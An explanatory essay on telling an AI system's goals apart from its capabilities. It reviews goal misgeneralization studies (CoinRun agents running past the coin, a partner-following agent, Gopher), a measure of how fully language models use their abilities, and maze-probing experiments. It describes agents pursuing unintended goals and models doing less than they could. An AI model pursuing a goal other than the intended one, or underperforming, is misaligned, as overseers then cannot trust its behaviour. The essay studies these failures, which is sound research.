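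An observer can't learn some facts about an agent's intentions from one environment, however much they see there. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair to someone if, according to its own world model, that person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. They prove that every pattern of decisions and results is compatible with an AI that intends to be fair, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. To show that an AI is biased, an observer would need evidence from inside it or a different definition of fairness.

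All of this assumes that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI might instead have learned to pursue something that usually goes with recovery, such as a good result on one blood test. If she knows nothing about how the two are related, she again can't rule out any choice in a new environment. She can infer a little more if she knows that at least 90 percent of patients who recover also have a good test result, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. In the original example, the AI could think B worse than A by at most 40 percentage points once everyone took the second drug. The uncertainty about its goal raises that limit to 64 points. If both goals favoured the same treatment for every patient in the original hospital, the AI's success there would be no evidence about which goal it had.

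## How do experiments separate capability from goal?

To find out whether the hospital's AI aims for recovery or for a good blood test, researchers could look for patients for whom these goals favour different treatments. Even then, a bad prescription could have at least three explanations. The AI may be unable to work out what would cure the patient, it may not have used its abilities fully, or it may be aiming for something else.

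### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so the agent could earn full reward by looking for coins or just by running to the right.

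Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it had been the same whether the agent pursued the coin or the end of the level.

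The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running to the right, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and carried on through it every time. But another part of the same agent, the critic, seemed to favour the wall. The critic is used in training to estimate how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. If an agent's goal is what its behaviour tends towards, this agent's goal was to go right, but someone who thinks, like Fodor, that a goal is an inner state might conclude from the critic that the goal was to reach the wall.

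More varied training made the unintended goal much less likely. When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

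Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent-or-device calculation could tell a wrong goal from a loss of capability. In a small grid, they treated every accessible square as a possible goal. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9 percent that a policy that always went to the goal's old location was an agent, and about 7 percent for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. It worked well here because the list of possible goals was bound to include the wrong square. In CoinRun, someone would have had to think of running to the right and add it to the list.

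### Being able to do something and aiming at it

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) proposes definitions of capability and goal that apply to any system that learns. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there in much less time than it would take to learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a better prompt or giving the model a little extra training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the task well without any tuning. By this definition, behaviour can be consistent with many goals at once, and the model need not represent or desire any of them.

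One example is a program that books flights by weighting the price, the number of stops and whether any of the flights are at night. Its user can make it choose the most expensive flight by changing the weights, so it is capable of that even if it never does it. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it doesn't record how many there are.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, a model can achieve the intended goal but behaves in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. The definition that Langosco and colleagues used doesn't require the model to be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose the coin is on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, and the agent runs to the end of the level. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization,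 because the agent behaves purposefully but earns no reward. Shah and colleagues would count it as a failure of capability.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" illustrates the difference with an agent that another team had built. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start. During training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. When it was later paired with a partner that went in the wrong order, it kept following and lost points at one sphere after another, although it could observe its score. An agent moving at random would have done better. The paper classifies this as a failure of goal. In a separate test, the agent's view of the world was upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, which the paper classifies as a failure of capability.

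The first classification is less certain than it looks. To succeed with a bad partner, the agent would have had to stop following and find the order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues think it could in principle have noticed its mistake easily, because it could see its rewards. But under their definition, the classification depends on whether this agent could quickly have learned to search for itself. The second classification depends on their requirement that there be a "non-trivial task" that the model does nearly perfectly. Without that restriction, an observer could say that the stuck agent's goal was to stay near the top of the map.

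### Wrong goal or missing ability?

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) objects that goal misgeneralization is often hard to distinguish from a failure of capability. Her example is a program that learned to classify skin tumours from photographs. If the malignant tumours tended to have a ruler beside them, the program may have learned to look for rulers. We could say that it competently pursues the goal of detecting rulers, or that it can't recognise malignant tumours, and both would be true.

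The coin agent may be a similar case. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such an agent might not recognise the coin in a different place. If so, running past the coin doesn't show that the agent has no interest in coins, just as a shopper who walks past coffee in an unfamiliar jar may still want coffee. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so seeing the coin had little influence on its behaviour. But that would be true whether the agent couldn't recognise a coin in the middle of a level or didn't care about it.

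The success of agents trained on varied levels doesn't settle this either. It shows that agents of the same design can learn to look for coins, but those agents had different training. A more direct test would be to train the original agent a little more, with coins in random places. If it took far longer than expected to start collecting them, it probably lacked some ability. If it started almost at once, it would count as having been capable all along under Shah and colleagues' definition, although it might just have learned quickly what a coin looks like.

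In one of their own examples, a lack of ability is a much less likely explanation. They gave the large language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of the two letters and then gave the answer. When the user asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?", and after the user typed 6, it correctly answered 8, so it could clearly do the sum. Yet it seems a stretch to say that Gopher was trying to ask a question, because it may only have been copying the form of the dialogues. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the study, similarly said in an interview quoted by Hadshar that such a system may just be following the wrong heuristic, and that "goal" is partly a shorthand.

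Hadshar adds that researchers can observe only a system's behaviour, and so can't know what goal it has learned, if any. That is too strong, since the measurements of the critic came from inside the agent. She also mentions the reply that if a system reliably behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it may not matter whether it actually has that goal. This reply works well for the coin agent if a goal is a disposition. The agent got past many different arrangements of obstacles to reach the right-hand end, and continued through the wall when it could, so it was adjusting its behaviour to keep moving right. It could have had the goal of moving right and also been unable to recognise a misplaced coin.

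### Doing less than one can

None of these experiments measured whether an agent was doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully a model uses its capabilities for a goal that someone has given it. Measures based on prediction alone can give a clumsy system a low score however hard it tries. To avoid this, they compare the model's performance with what it could have achieved:

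goal-directedness = (actual − chance) / (full use − chance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best tower is 18 cm. If the model measures accurately enough to find the best two blocks but its towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 2/3. A second model also averages 17 cm, but it measures too inaccurately to do any better. Its score is 1 because it achieves all the improvement over chance that its abilities allow.

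The hard part is estimating how well a model would do if it made full use of its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested each model on each part separately. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations is the estimate for a model that fully uses its capabilities. They applied the same method to four tasks.

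| Task | What the model had to do | What they tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as nearly equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | Those three, and building |
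| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights at first | All five |

There were three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A measurement was typically wrong by about 10 percent, but the model could take any number of measurements. The distractions were passages from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results are of limited use for judging later systems. Most of the eight models fell short of full use of their capabilities on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

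The models built worse towers than they could have, mostly because they measured the blocks too few times. Each took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead without doing so.

High scores did not always go with good performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

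A model might also do worse on a larger task because long conversations confuse it. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main explanation, although it may have been for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, which inability alone would not explain. Even with encouragement, however, it remained well below the figure for full use of its capabilities.

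A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that the model could do the parts of the task better than it did, but the model may still have been unable to see how the parts fit together. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always had the right idea, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

A high score is harder to interpret, because the figure for full use depends on how hard a model tries on the parts. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four by about 0.4, and the average of sixteen by about 0.2. Any model that can calculate an average could therefore reach whatever accuracy was needed by taking more measurements. Yet in one published transcript, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three, although estimating the height was its only task. A model that was equally careless with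 one block and with five would get a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. Their scores are best read as comparing a model's effort on a large task with its effort on small ones.

We also can't tell from a low score whether a model made little effort or pursued a competing goal. For example, if developers trained a model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement would serve that goal well. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals save energy while pursuing other goals.

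The measure can't identify the competing goal because it takes the goal as given. If the model in the example built towers averaging 13 cm, its score would be −2/3. An observer might suspect that it was trying to build low towers, but she would have to think of that goal herself and calculate a new score for it. Everitt and colleagues found that the models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the team would like to see hundreds of tasks in many different domains.

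### Turning the grid around

Arghal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that picked up useless keys, for other unintended goals. They showed it a whole maze as text and asked it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. They then reflected the maze, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of mazes, they found no statistically significant difference in how well the model did.

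This is good evidence against a preference for one direction. An agent that had learned to run to the right would have failed when the goal was on the left. The tests can't detect a preference for features that turn with the maze, such as open spaces or keys.

The model also made more mistakes in harder mazes. It chose a best move 97 percent of the time in the smallest mazes and 79 percent in the largest. It was always right in mazes with no internal walls, but only two thirds of the time in the most complicated ones. If it had been trying to reach some other square, it should have gone wrong in the easy mazes too, so its errors look more like a limit on ability. They could also reflect a lack of effort, because Arghal and colleagues ran the model on its lowest reasoning setting so that it would finish reasoning about the harder mazes.

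### Was the model drawn to the key?

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The useless keys it picked up in 17 percent of runs were in mazes with no door. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that it misread its instructions, which included the statements that keys unlock doors and that it must pick up the key before it can open a door. It might have treated fetching the key as a requirement even without a door, which would be a mistake about the task rather than a separate goal. Removing those statements, or calling the key a pebble, would help to tell these explanations apart.

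In another test, the maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, and Arghal and colleagues concluded that it was biased towards that route. If the model were equally likely to take either route, a split this uneven in about a hundred runs would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But the model might have favoured that route even without the key, for example if it tends to move down first and the route starts that way.

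The model was also run in matching mazes without the key, which is the right comparison, but the paper doesn't report how often it took the same route there. If it did so 50 percent of the time, the key probably attracted it, but if it did so 67 percent of the time, the key made no difference. The squares the model visited with and without the key overlapped by only about 66 percent on average. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs without a key might differ just as much. The 67.3 percent is therefore not yet evidence of a bias.

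A model that clearly prefers the route with the key to an equally short route without it could still be aiming mainly for the goal square, since taking the key adds no steps. To measure how strongly the model favors the key, a researcher could make the route with the key two steps longer, then four, then six, and see when the model switches to the shorter route.

### A map inside the model

A false belief may also cause a wrong move, and none of these behavioural tests can rule that out. To examine the model's beliefs about its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, like the one in the Othello study, to identify each square as a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position. The probe was correct about 70 percent of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

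They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The model's moves generally fit the real maze better than they fit the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 100 percent were right in the real maze, depending on the kind of maze. So the probe was probably missing information that the model used. The moves fit the decoded map better when Arghal and colleagues considered up to ten possible positions for the goal and the model instead of one. But with more positions to choose from, it is easier to find one that makes a move look sensible.

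They also looked for plans in the model's internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, another probe predicted its next move correctly 66 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing. Before the model had started reasoning, a probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in about 7 percent of cases, against 0.1 percent by chance. These results suggest that the model had planned some of its route in advance, although guessing that it would keep going straight might also beat chance.

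To check whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts when they did this at one layer of the network, but always changed when they did it at all layers at once. However, replacing the activity for the whole maze at every layer is not very different from showing the model another maze. The Othello experiment gave stronger evidence that a model used its internal map, because the researchers changed only a single piece in that map.

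Even a perfect map would not show what the model's goal is. The probe finds the square that the instructions label as the goal, but a model trying to avoid that square would also need to know where it is. Researchers could ask the model to avoid the square and compare its internal activity with its activity when asked to reach it. Any difference would be a better place to look for the model's goal than the map, which might be the same in both cases.
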